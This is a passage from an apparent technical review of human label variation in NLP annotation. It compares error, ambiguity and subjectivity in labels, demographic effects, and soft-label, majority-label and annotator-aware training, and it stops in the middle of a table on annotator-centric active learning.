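Explanations can expose a misunderstanding that repeat labels would miss. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used them to build *VariErr NLI*, a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which ChaosNLI also uses. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

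By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels were errors, counting each label once per item. Removing each annotator's rejected labels raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50. Error by the annotators' own standards therefore accounted for a good deal of the disagreement, but a good deal remained. Alpha rose to 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. That increase is less informative, because removing labels that others reject tends to raise agreement whatever the cause of the disagreement.

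The rule can also classify a defensible label as an error. In one item, a text puts the price of newspaper preprints "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and annotators decided whether it follows that the preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" but later rejected the explanation for that label, so the label counts as an error, even though two other annotators found the explanation valid.

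Explanations help to identify items with two readings. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) examines LiveNLI, a small dataset in which annotators explained their labels, and finds that they often disagreed because they were answering different questions about the same pair of sentences. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts explanations from LiveNLI and VariErr by type of reasoning. Annotators who reasoned the same way were very likely to choose the same label, which means much of the disagreement came from differences in reasoning.

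Annotators may not notice that an item is ambiguous. LiveNLI let people choose several labels, but *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that they chose a single label in 83% of responses. The paper concludes that labels vary mostly because people differ from one another, not because each person is uncertain. These differences aren't necessarily subjective, since people who each notice a different reading of an ambiguous item can confidently choose different labels.

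### Patterns across many items

Basile used a simulation to show that difficulty and subjectivity are separate, and that a majority vote mixes them together. Ten simulated annotators, five from each of two backgrounds, labelled 1,000 items as 0 or 1. The difficulty setting controlled how often they chose the wrong label, and the subjectivity setting controlled how many items had a correct label that depended on the annotator's background. Basile varied both settings from 0 to 0.4 and trained a small neural network on each dataset.

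Entropy would be a poor way to tell subjectivity from error in these data. A subjective item with no mistakes splits exactly 5–5. An objective item on which each annotator has a 40% chance of error splits 5–5 or 6–4 about 56% of the time, so its entropy is usually as high or nearly as high.

When Basile trained and tested on majority labels, accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but this relationship weakened as more items became subjective. One likely reason is that two groups of five annotators produce ties, which a majority vote can only settle arbitrarily. When Basile trained and tested a separate classifier for each annotator, accuracy followed difficulty much more closely. The simulation makes this easy because, unlike in most real datasets, each annotator labels every item and is consistent apart from random mistakes.

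Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, in *ARTICLE*, estimate the quality of an annotator's work from whether their labels are consistent with one another. Unlike agreement with the majority, this measure doesn't penalise annotators for unusual views that they apply consistently.

### How much of the variation belongs to items and how much to people

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, combine these ideas in one statistical framework. In their model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on five terms:

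- μⱼ, the interpretation of the item that people share
- δᵢⱼ, the annotator's own lasting interpretation of that item
- βⱼ, the item's difficulty or ambiguity
- ρᵢ, the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness
- σᵢⱼₜ, passing influences such as tiredness

The terms correspond closely to the four comments. Careless clicking falls under σ, two readings under β, different thresholds under ρ, and different values under δ.

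Estimating all five at once would take more data than most projects collect, so Chew and colleagues fitted three simpler models to VariErr. These were mixed-effects logistic regressions, which estimate how much the log-odds of an outcome vary between items and between annotators.

| Outcome | Variance between items | Variance between annotators | Other variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05 between occasions |
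| An annotator later rejects their own label | 0.00 | 1.41 | None estimated |
| An annotator accepts a label and its explanation | 0.94 | 1.16 for the person judging, 0.02 for the person who gave the label | 0.23 between pairs of people |

Chew and colleagues consider a single truth defensible when items account for most of the variance and ambiguity consistently predicts error. Disagreement then comes mainly from hard items, and better instructions or more context should reduce it. If annotators and particular pairs of annotators account for most of the variance, modelling people separately makes more sense. They expect most tasks to fall between these cases, and they place VariErr nearer to separate truths.

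The evidence for that placement is weaker than it looks. Error measured against the consensus varies six times as much between items as between annotators, which favours a single truth. The opposite result for self-rejection may largely reflect how readily each of the four people admits a mistake. In the third model, the biggest difference is also in strictness about explanations, which is not the same as having a different view of what the sentences mean. A typical label has about a 90% chance of acceptance, but this falls to about 76% with a judge one standard deviation stricter than average and rises to 97% with one who is one standard deviation more lenient.

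The best evidence for separate truths would be pairs of annotators who consistently accept each other's reasoning, but in the third model, pairs account for only about a tenth of the variance attributed to the four sources. The 16 pairs include each annotator paired with themselves, so some of this variance may come from people favouring their own explanations. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training, and that four annotators on one task are too few to settle the matter.

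Chew and colleagues found that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus, yet annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on these items. We would expect this if annotators had settled on different readings that made sense to them. However, the study identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels, so the link between ambiguity and disagreement is partly circular.

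### Separating careless work from differences between groups

VariErr's method needs explanations and a second round of annotation. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) developed *NUTMEG* for datasets that have only the labels and some information about each annotator's group. It builds on MACE, which, like Dawid and Skene's method, estimates one true label per item and each annotator's reliability. NUTMEG estimates a true label for each group on each item.

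The model assumes that annotator j answers properly with probability θⱼ, the annotator's competence, and then always gives their group's true label. Otherwise the annotator picks a label by personal habit, whatever the item. Fitting the model estimates the competences, habits and group labels that best explain the whole dataset. If members of a minority keep agreeing with one another against the majority, the fitted model gives their group a different true label rather than giving them low competence.

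Suppose five women call a comment offensive and five men call it harmless. All ten have a competence of 0.8 and otherwise choose at random, so each gives their group's true label 90% of the time. If a method assumes one true label for everyone, the two answers are equally likely. Under NUTMEG's assumption that each group has its own true label, the odds are 9⁵ to 1 (about 59,000 to 1) that "offensive" is the women's label, and the same that "harmless" is the men's.

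Assuming that each group has only one true label can also create apparent differences between groups. If three of the five women and two of the five men say "offensive", the odds are 9 to 1 that the women's label is "offensive" and 9 to 1 that the men's is "harmless". The model therefore assigns an 82% probability to the groups disagreeing, although they differ by a single vote. It treats the minority labels within each group as mistakes, when the women may simply disagree with one another.

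Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels per item. Its estimates of annotator competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed more often, MACE and the other standard methods became less accurate about the minority's labels, while NUTMEG stayed accurate. The simulated annotators' behaviour matched NUTMEG's assumptions, so these results show its performance under favourable conditions.

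Capturing the views of a small group takes many more labels per item. When a minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to capture its views with 92% accuracy, but when it made up 10%, more than 15 were needed. With five randomly chosen annotators per item, 59% of items would have no annotator from a 10% minority.

On real data, the results depended on the task. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on politeness and offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's label distribution better than those trained on majority labels, MACE's labels or the raw individual labels. For offensiveness, the differences were not significant. Ivey and colleagues suggest that these groups didn't differ systematically about offensiveness, although the comments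 were highly subjective.

### The limits of demographic groups

Ivey and colleagues' explanation points to the general objection that demographic groups predict individual judgements poorly. Assuming that a person shares the average view of their group is known as the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether information about groups helps a model that already learns from each annotator's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people and added a component to the model for each gender, age, education or sexual orientation group. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. Including the real groups did not significantly improve the model compared with random groups or no groups. For women, the macro F1 scores were 62.3 with real groups, 62.4 with random groups and 62.2 with none.

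*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models predict a person's labels better when given that person's age, gender, race and education. The tests included people whose labels were not in the training data, because these details may add nothing once a model has been trained on someone's labels. For these new people, the details gave almost no improvement over the text alone across five tasks. They did help for annotators in the training data, but mainly for those with a unique combination of details, which identified the individual. Giving the model an identification number for each annotator helped much more.

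Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a reply in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. In three datasets, no single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in an item's labels, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. But Wang and colleagues argue that testing predictions for individuals hides small, systematic effects. When a model predicts the average of n people's labels, the expected squared error is

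(error in the predicted average) + σ²/n,

where σ² is the variance of the personal differences that demographics can't explain. For one person, the second term can swamp any improvement in the first. For a large group, it almost disappears.

Two groups can differ a lot even when group membership explains little of the variation in labels. If the labels for an item split evenly overall and the two groups are the same size, group membership explains a share of the variation equal to the square of the gap between the groups. Suppose 62.5% of women and 37.5% of men call a comment offensive. The gap of 25 points explains only 6.25% of the variation, and a guess based on gender would be wrong for 37.5% of people. A company that wants to know whether a policy suits both groups would still care about that gap.

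Wang and colleagues' experiments partly support this reply. Giving language models an annotator's profile and having them reason about it hardly changed their accuracy in predicting individuals' judgments (from 0.587 to 0.588), and slightly reduced it for models with further training. But the squared error in the predicted share of people who would find a text offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.128, and from 0.120 to 0.075 for models with further training.

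Some of this gain may not come from knowledge about groups. A model given only the text may produce the same yes-or-no answer for nearly everyone, so its predicted share of yes answers is close to 0 or 1. Adding profiles varies the answers, which could bring the share closer to the truth even if the answers reflect little about the groups. The profiles also improved the models' direct estimates of how a broad population would see the text, which surprised Wang and colleagues because those estimates shouldn't depend on the individual annotator. Shuffling the profiles, much as the 2023 experiment shuffled the groups, would show how much of the gain depends on accurate information.

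A split between annotators may still be subjective even if demographic groups don't explain it. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues mention attitudes, moral values and psychological traits as other influences. They also expect demographics to matter more when the text is about the groups concerned, which it often wasn't in their data.

### Unanimous labels on a divisive question

Low entropy does not prove that a question is objective, because the annotators may be too alike. Suppose 90% of older people and 10% of younger people would call a comment offensive, and the population is half old and half young. The population's entropy is then 1 bit. If all ten annotators are students, the expected split is 9–1, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, and they will be unanimous 35% of the time. With more students, the estimate would converge on 0.47 bits rather than 1.

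The two groups of annotators disagreed completely on the Brexit tweet about a refugee, but its entropy would also have been zero if the researchers alone had labelled it.

To catch careless work, LiveNLI included 12 items on which the annotators of an earlier dataset had all agreed. The new annotators disagreed about these items too, so treating the earlier labels as correct could have penalised people for reasonable answers.

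Strict rules can also make annotators agree on labels that the public doesn't agree with. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to make their annotators agree, and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights.

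## Training on every label or on the majority label: objectives and theory

Labels for the same item may differ because of error, ambiguity or subjectivity, so anyone who trains a model on them has to choose what it should predict. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, which measures how badly those probabilities fit the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy. If the model gave probability q to the label an annotator chose, the loss for that label is −log₂ q bits.

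There are four ways to apply this loss to an item x with m annotators. In the table, q(k, x) is the probability the model assigns to label k for item x, p(k) is the share of annotators who chose k, M is the majority label and yⱼ is the label from annotator j. The last column gives the best prediction for the comment that six people called offensive and four did not.

| Objective | Loss for one item | Best prediction for the 6–4 comment |
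|---|---|---|
| Majority label | −log₂ q(M, x) | 1 for "offensive" |
| Soft label | −Σ p(k) log₂ q(k, x), summed over labels | 0.6 for "offensive" |
| Individual labels without identity | −(1/m) Σ log₂ q(yⱼ, x), summed over annotators | 0.6 for "offensive" |
| Annotator-aware | −(1/m) Σ log₂ q(yⱼ, x, j), summed over annotators | 1 for each person's own label |

Only the annotator-aware model receives j, the annotator's identity, as an input. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes building such a model either by training a separate model for each annotator or by training a single model with a separate output for each.

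### Separate records and soft labels give the same loss

The second and third objectives are the same. Suppose n(k) of the m annotators chose label k. The term log₂ q(k, x) then appears n(k) times in the sum over annotators, so grouping equal terms gives

(1/m) Σ log₂ q(yⱼ, x) = Σ (n(k)/m) log₂ q(k, x) = Σ p(k) log₂ q(k, x).

Negating each expression turns the first into the loss for individual labels and the last into the loss for the soft label. For example, if a model predicts 0.7 for the 6–4 comment, six labels each have a loss of 0.515 bits and four each have a loss of 1.737 bits, for an average of 1.004. The soft-label loss is 0.6 × 0.515 + 0.4 × 1.737, which is also 1.004.

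This holds for every prediction a model could make, so the gradients of both objectives point in the same direction at every step. Separate records add information only if training uses them to connect one person's labels across items. The proof fails at the grouping step for an annotator-aware model, because the model can predict different probabilities for two people who chose the same label.

Annotation entropy sets the lowest loss that a model can reach when it isn't told which annotator gave each label. As Singh and colleagues point out, cross-entropy against a soft label equals the entropy of the label distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's prediction from it. If 60% of annotators choose a label and the model predicts 0.7, the entropy is 0.971 bits and the divergence is 0.033 bits. Training can remove only the divergence.

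The equality holds for a single item, but across a dataset the two methods can weight items differently. If every label counts equally, an item with 200 labels has more than 60 times the weight of an item with three. Soft-label training usually gives every item the same weight, but multiplying each item's loss by its number of labels would make the two methods match.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) groups soft labels with majority labels as two ways of resolving disagreement into a single training target, and contrasts both with methods that learn from the disagreeing labels directly. The proof suggests a different grouping, in which a method that uses every label but ignores who gave it belongs with soft labels.

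### What can differ when the target is the same

Training methods whose losses are equal only on average can still produce different models. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) compared soft labels with methods that show the model one label per item on each pass through the data in *Same Target, Different Basins*. One method, stochastic label sampling, draws the label at random from the item's label distribution. Another, multipass, cycles through the item's actual labels in a shuffled order.

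Under stochastic sampling, the 6–4 comment is labelled offensive in about 60% of passes, so the expected loss equals the soft-label loss, but individual training steps vary. If the model already predicts 0.6, the soft label gives zero gradient, while each sampled label moves the prediction up or down. The variance of the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores is 1 − Σp², which is also the formula for pairwise disagreement, so sampling adds noise mainly on contested items.

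Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested these methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photos that people sorted into ten categories such as cat and truck, with about 50 labels per photo. With all the labels available, soft and sampled labels gave almost the same results. Over ten runs, the average cross-entropy on new photos (in natural logarithms) was 0.510 for soft labels and 0.505 for sampled ones, compared with 0.728 for majority labels. When they gave each photo the label distribution of another photo, accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance.

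They then simulated datasets with 5, 10, 25 and 50 labels per photo. Showing one label at a time gave a lower loss than soft labels in all 12 comparisons. With stochastic sampling and five labels per photo, for example, the loss was 0.560, against 0.586 for soft labels. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, and with only five runs per comparison, none could have been, even if one method had done better in all five.

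One plausible explanation is that five labels give a poor estimate of the true shares. Soft-label training repeats the same inaccurate target on every pass, while the noise from changing labels may stop the model from fitting that target too closely. In line with this, the improvement tended to be larger for photos whose sampled labels were further from the full distribution, but the correlation was only about 0.05 to 0.16. The labels also had to change often. In a separate test with the full distributions, keeping each sampled label for 50 passes raised the loss from 0.503 to 0.669, presumably because the model had time to learn one person's choice as if it were the only answer.

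The "basins" of the title are regions of low loss in the space of possible model weights. Models trained on sampled labels ended in flatter regions than those trained on soft labels, so small changes to their weights raised the loss less. The largest curvature averaged 105 for sampled labels and 242 for soft labels. Researchers often associate flatness with better performance on new data, but the two methods had nearly identical accuracy with the full set of labels. The study covers one dataset and one type of network, so the possible benefit with few labels needs testing on others.

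### How much error a vote removes

Using majority labels changes the training target, which can be an improvement if every item has a true label that annotators sometimes miss. If each annotator errs independently with probability ε, the majority of three is wrong when two or three of them err, which has probability 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

| Annotators per item | Wrong majority labels if each person errs 20% of the time | Wrong majority labels if each person errs 40% of the time |
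|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 26.7% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 21.3% |

With three annotators, voting removes nearly half of the errors at the lower rate but only about an eighth at the higher one.

In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) worked out when majority vote is the best possible way to combine labels. With two labels and annotators who all have the same error rate, it is best only if the rarer label's share of the items is larger than the error rate. Toxicity data can easily fail to meet this condition. If 10% of comments are offensive and annotators err 20% of the time, a 2–1 vote for "offensive" leaves odds of (0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.2), or 4 to 9, that the comment is offensive, so it is probably harmless.

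Even the best single label can be a poor training target, because it doesn't show how close the vote was. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) therefore compared training on aggregated labels with training on separate ones in *To Aggregate or Not?*. Their separate method averages the loss over an item's labels, which is equivalent to using soft labels. They assume that annotators err independently and that the chance of an error depends only on the item's true label, which would make a subtle insult as likely to be mislabelled as a blatant one.

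Their theory gives an upper limit on how much worse the trained classifier can be than the best available one. One part of the limit grows with the error rate of the training labels, which voting reduces. Another reflects the luck of having a particular set of N items, and keeping the labels separate can reduce that part, as if the dataset were η times larger. The limit is lower for separate labels when

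α ≤ √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) × (1 − 1/√η),

where α is the reduction in the error rate from voting and 1 − δ is the confidence level.

With three annotators, α is 0.096 when individuals err 20% of the time and 0.048 when they err 40% of the time. If η were so large that the final factor was 1, the most favourable case for separate labels, then at 95% confidence separate labels would have the lower of the two limits in datasets of up to about 160 items at the 20% error rate and up to about 650 at the 40% rate. Wei and colleagues conclude that separate labels are preferable when noise is high or annotators are few, because in both cases voting removes too little error to make up for the information it discards.

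The rule about noise has exceptions, because α is also small when there is little error to remove. For three annotators who each err 5% of the time, α is only 0.043. With 49 annotators, voting cuts a 20% error rate by almost 20 percentage points and a 40% rate by about 32, so the higher noise level favours voting.

The formal result is also weaker than the intuition. Under the formula Wei and colleagues give for η, extra labels have no effect until an item has about 27. With three annotators, the worst-case limit is therefore never lower for separate labels if voting reduces error at all. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a lower limit doesn't guarantee better performance, so their experiments matter more.

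Those experiments partly support the conclusion. On photos with simulated errors, separate labels tended to do better when noise was high or annotators were few, and aggregated labels did better otherwise. On two small two-class datasets, aggregated labels generally did better.

The results with real annotators support only one side of the rule. On CIFAR-10N, which has three labels per photo and an error rate of about 18%, accuracy was 89.8% with separate labels and 89.5% with majority labels. Wei and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but the p-value was 0.708, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They mistakenly read a p-value above 0.05 as a reason to reject the hypothesis of no difference. On CIFAR-10H, where less than 10% of labels were wrong, majority labels did better. With 49 labels per photo, accuracy was 81.7% with majority labels and 80.8% with separate labels.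 The advantage of majority labels was statistically significant across the comparisons with 15 or more labels per photo.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found the opposite on CIFAR-10H, where soft labels gave 86.9% accuracy and majority labels gave 85.7%. One possible reason is that Wei and colleagues report each method's best test accuracy, which would hide any later decline from overfitting. Singh and colleagues saw overfitting begin earlier with majority-label training.

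### How quickly extra annotators help

In *How many labelers do you have?* (2022, revised October 2026), Cheng, Asi and Duchi allow some items to be harder than others. In their basic model, each item has a score t, a weighted sum of its features. Each annotator independently calls the item offensive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is 50% at t = 0, 73% at t = 1 and 88% at t = 2. All annotators share the same weights, so any disagreement about an item is random.

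A model learning those weights can get their relative sizes or their overall size wrong. The relative sizes determine which items fall on the offensive side of the boundary at t = 0, so errors in them cause classification errors. The overall size determines how confident the predictions are, so errors in it cause calibration errors. For example, doubling every weight leaves each yes-or-no decision unchanged but turns a prediction of 73% into 88%.

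Cheng and colleagues compare logistic regression trained on all the labels with logistic regression trained on majority labels. The first method averages over each item's labels and ignores who gave them, so their basic comparison is between soft labels and majority labels.

Training on majority labels leads to poor calibration. If each of 25 annotators has a 60% chance of calling an item offensive, the majority will do so 85% of the time, and a model trained on majority labels learns to output 85%. That output accurately predicts a vote among 25 people but overestimates the chance that one person would call the item offensive. The problem gets worse with more annotators, because the overall size of the learned weights grows in proportion to the square root of their number. Correcting this from the majority labels alone requires knowing both how many people voted and how scores translate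 into probabilities, because the same 85% could come from a single annotator who calls such items offensive 85% of the time.

Training on majority labels makes the classifier improve more slowly as annotators are added. When the features follow a normal distribution and the model is correct, the variance of the estimated boundary falls as 1/m with all labels but only as 1/√m with majority labels, where m is the number of annotators per example. Ignoring constant factors, going from one annotator to 16 reduces the variance to a sixteenth with all labels and to a quarter with majority labels.

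The rate is slower because few items have an uncertain majority label. Near the boundary, each annotator says "offensive" with probability of about 1/2 + t/4, while the observed share among m annotators typically varies by about 1/(2√m). The majority is therefore in doubt only when t is within about 2/√m of zero, and the proportion of items in this band is proportional to 1/√m. Inside the band, the probability that the majority label is "offensive" changes with t about √m times as fast as the probability for a single label, so the majority label is about m times as informative. Averaged over all items, the information is proportional to m × 1/√m = √m, compared with m when all labels are used.

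The size of the gap depends on how many items lie near the boundary. Cheng and colleagues describe this with an exponent β: the share of items whose probability is within a small distance d of 50% is proportional to dᵝ. A value near 0 means that a large share of items are almost coin tosses, while a high value means that very few are. The band then holds a share of items proportional to m^(−β/2), so the variance with majority labels is larger by a factor of m^(β/2). For 16 annotators, ignoring constants, this gives:

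| β | Variance with all labels | Variance with majority labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1/16 | About 1/16 | About 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 1 (normally distributed features) | 1/16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1 | 16 |

Above 2, additional annotators make the majority-label classifier worse, because the votes become so consistent that many different boundaries can separate the training items almost perfectly. Cheng and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to majority labels can improve on these rates.

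### When the model is wrong

The advantage of using all labels depends on having the right curve from scores to probabilities. Suppose every annotator clicks at random 20% of the time. The chance of an "offensive" label then levels off at 10% and 90%, but a logistic curve continues towards 0 and 1, so it can't match. Even if infinitely many annotators gave the exact share of "offensive" labels for each item, the fitted curve would miss some of those shares, and the estimated boundary would depend on which items were in the dataset. The boundary's variance therefore stops falling as annotators are added.

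Majority labels avoid this limit. If each annotator is right more often than wrong, adding annotators makes the majority label more reliable, whatever the exact shape of the curve. With normally distributed features, the variance continues to fall as 1/√m. Majority labels are therefore better when there are enough annotators, but with only a few, using a slightly wrong curve may do less harm than discarding the proportions. Cheng and colleagues show that estimating the curve from the data and then refitting the model to all the labels can also recover the faster 1/m rate. One version estimates a separate reliability for each annotator, so it does use annotator identity.

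Cheng and Duchi (2025) extend the case for aggregation in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*. They prove that as the number of labels per item grows, training on the majority label leads to the best classifier under a very wide range of loss functions, including some that fail when the classifier is trained on individual labels.

Their most striking example is ranking three or more options from pairwise comparisons. Under the ranking rule they study, no convex loss (the kind that is easiest to minimise) on single comparisons is guaranteed to produce the right order. Minimising squared error against the options' combined win rates is guaranteed to do so, provided there are at least as many comparisons as options. Win rates preserve proportions, so this result supports combining labels before training but not reducing them to a single winner.

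In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on all the labels mostly worked better than training on the majority label. It improved both classification and calibration on a set of 108 photos of two similar blue birds, with 39 labels per photo. On the full CIFAR-10H dataset, the two methods barely differed, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the photos. Training on all the labels did better on the 441 photos where at most 90% of annotators agreed. These tests counted errors against individual annotators' answers, and predicting those answers is a different goal from recovering one correct label per photo.

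The theory describes what happens as the number of items becomes very large while the number of features stays fixed. Cheng and colleagues note that their formulas don't apply when a model can fit every training label perfectly, as large neural networks often can.

### Why the two theories seem to conflict

Wei and colleagues recommend training on separate labels when noise is high, while Cheng and colleagues find that the advantage of training on all labels shrinks as a problem gets noisier. These findings conflict partly because the two papers use "noise" differently. In Wei and colleagues' model, a higher error rate affects blatant insults as much as borderline ones. In Cheng and colleagues' model, a noisier problem has more borderline items, whose majority labels carry the most information, so majority voting discards less information.

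The two papers also account for errors differently. Wei and colleagues' limit includes a penalty for wrong training labels that remains however large the dataset becomes, so the limit favours voting as N grows. In Cheng and colleagues' large-sample analysis, a correct model averages out random errors, so voting only loses information.

The lasting disadvantage comes from the worst-case calculation and doesn't always occur. If annotators err less than half the time on every kind of item, the true label is still the most common one, and a flexible model with enough data can learn it from separate labels.

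A small example with Wei and colleagues' type of noise shows how both conclusions can hold. Suppose three comments are so similar that they must have the same true label, and three different annotators judge each one. The final answer can come from a vote over all nine labels or over the three majority labels.

| Individual error rate | Final error with all nine labels | Final error with three majority labels |
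|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.96% | 3.02% |
| 40% | 26.66% | 28.45% |

Using all nine labels is better at both error rates. As noise increases, the benefit grows from 1.06 to 1.79 percentage points, as Wei and colleagues would predict, but the proportional reduction in errors shrinks from 35% to 6%. Cheng and colleagues compare ratios of variances, so their result corresponds to the proportional measure.

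### Two camps that never agree

Both theories assume a single underlying truth. Wei and colleagues give each item one true label. Cheng and colleagues give all annotators the same boundary and assume that each is more likely than not to place an item on the correct side of it. Neither model allows for an annotator who consistently and sincerely takes the opposite view.

Suppose 60% of a population belongs to camp A and 40% to camp B. Camp A finds insults offensive and swearing harmless, while camp B thinks the reverse. Nobody ever makes a mistake, and the two camps disagree about every comment. Every item then has an entropy of 0.971 bits. With many annotators per item, the four objectives lead to these predictions:

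| Training objective | Probability that an insult is offensive | Probability that swearing is offensive | Correct for camp A | Correct for camp B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Soft label | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Individual labels without identity | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Annotator-aware | 1 for A, 0 for B | 0 for A, 1 for B | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns take the more probable label as the model's answer. The majority label leaves out camp B's view. A soft label records that 40% of people disagree, but it gives camp A's answer a probability of 0.6 on every comment and doesn't show that the same people dissent each time. Only the annotator-aware model recovers both views.

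The label distributions would be the same if everyone shared camp A's view but gave the wrong answer 40% of the time. With three random annotators per comment, camp B would win the vote on 35.2% of the comments, which matches the share of wrong majority labels in the earlier table. Under a theory that assumes one true label per comment, all of those would be errors, and the purpose of using soft labels for such noisy data would be to learn camp A's view more efficiently.

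Knowing who gave each label makes it possible to distinguish the two explanations. Under both, two randomly chosen people agree on 52% of comments on average. But if there are two camps, each pair agrees on either every comment or none, whereas if everyone makes random errors, every pair agrees on about 52% of comments.

Recording who gave each label does not preserve disagreement if the method still assumes that each item has one true label. Dawid and Skene's method, for example, can estimate that members of camp B always give the "wrong" answer, and would then reverse their labels and count them as extra evidence for camp A's view. An annotator-aware model instead uses the same records to predict the label each person would give.

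A soft label is enough if the goal is only to estimate what share of this population would object to a comment. It is less useful if the annotators don't represent the people the model will serve. Suppose camp A, which finds insults offensive, makes up 60% of annotators but only 30% of a platform's users. An annotator-aware model can reweight its predictions to estimate that 30% of users find insults offensive, while a soft-label model will still output 60%.

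The annotator-aware model has to learn which camp each person belongs to, and in this extreme example one earlier label from that person is enough. Without an earlier label or other useful information about the person, its best prediction is 0.6, the same as the soft-label model's. If every annotator in the dataset labelled only one comment, their identities would not improve its predictions, because no two labels would come from the same person.

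## Active learning experiments on tasks with high or polarised disagreement

Active learning tries to reduce the cost of labelling data. It trains a model on the labels collected so far, uses the model to pick the unlabelled items that look most informative, asks people to label those, and repeats until the money runs out or the model is good enough.

In 2024, van der Meer and colleagues extended this to the choice of who labels each item. One of the two findings they highlight is that their method outperforms learning from aggregated labels when agreement is polarised. Their own numbers don't support this, and much of the advantage they report may come from how they trained the models. The study also used only TinyBERT, a very small language model, so its results may not carry over to larger ones. If polarisation did predict where the method works better, a histogram of entropies could show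 in advance where it was worth using.

### Choosing an item, then an annotator

Active learning usually picks items by uncertainty sampling, which selects those where the model's predicted distribution has the highest entropy. This makes sense if every item has one correct label and the annotator always knows it. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* lists both among the standard assumptions of active learning, and argues that uncertainty sampling is unsuitable when people have good reasons to differ. If annotators split 6–4 on a comment, a correct prediction of 0.6 has nearly the maximum entropy, so uncertainty sampling keeps selecting the comment even though the model has little left to learn from it. One alternative is to train a second model to predict how much annotators will disagree, then pick the items where that prediction differs most from the classifier's own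 entropy. The difference would be about zero for the 6–4 comment.

Van der Meer and colleagues tried both random selection and uncertainty sampling. For each chosen item, their method then picks one annotator and adds that person's label to the training data. The same item can come up again in a later round, with a different annotator. They compared four ways to pick the annotator:

- Random choice takes any available annotator.
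- Label minority takes the person who has most often given the label that is rarest in the data so far.
- Semantic diversity takes the person whose earlier items are least similar in meaning to the new one.
- Representation diversity summarises each person's earlier items and labels as a list of numbers, and takes the person whose list is least like those of the other available annotators.

All the strategies except random choice are designed to give minority labels more weight than their numbers alone would give them. They are inspired by John Rawls, the political philosopher who judged a society by how its worst-off members fare. Here, the worst-off are the annotators whose labels the model predicts worst.

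Van der Meer and colleagues hid the labels in three existing datasets and revealed them on request, so the method could choose only among people who had already labelled the item. There were about 73 such people per conversation in DICES, the chatbot safety data, but only three or four per item in the moral tweets (MFTC) and the hate speech comments (MHS). For a tweet with three annotators, the choice shrinks from three candidates at the first request to one at the last.

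### Soft labels on both sides

The study has two baselines. Ordinary active learning picks items in the same two ways but receives all of an item's labels at once. Full-data training, called passive learning in the study, uses every training label from the start. Both baselines train on soft labels, so "aggregated" in the claim doesn't mean majority labels.

The annotator-centric method doesn't use annotators' identities in training either. TinyBERT receives only the text and predicts one distribution for all annotators. Given the same labels, it therefore has the same target as a model trained on soft labels, except for how items are weighted. Any advantage has to come from which labels it receives, when it receives them, or how the training is set up.

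Besides the usual F1 and Jensen-Shannon divergence, van der Meer and colleagues compute both scores against each annotator's own labels and average them across annotators. A worst-off score covers only the tenth of annotators whose labels the model predicts worst. In the table, the annotator-centric rows give the range over all eight combinations of item and annotator selection. F1 is out of 100, and lower divergence is better.

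| Dataset and method | F1 | Divergence | Mean per-annotator F1 | Worst-off divergence | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DICES** | | | | | |
| Annotator-centric | 53.2–63.1 | 0.098–0.142 | 42.4–44.2 | 0.370–0.453 | 30–38% |
| Ordinary, random items | 59.1 | 0.112 | 41.4 | 0.425 | 0.1% |
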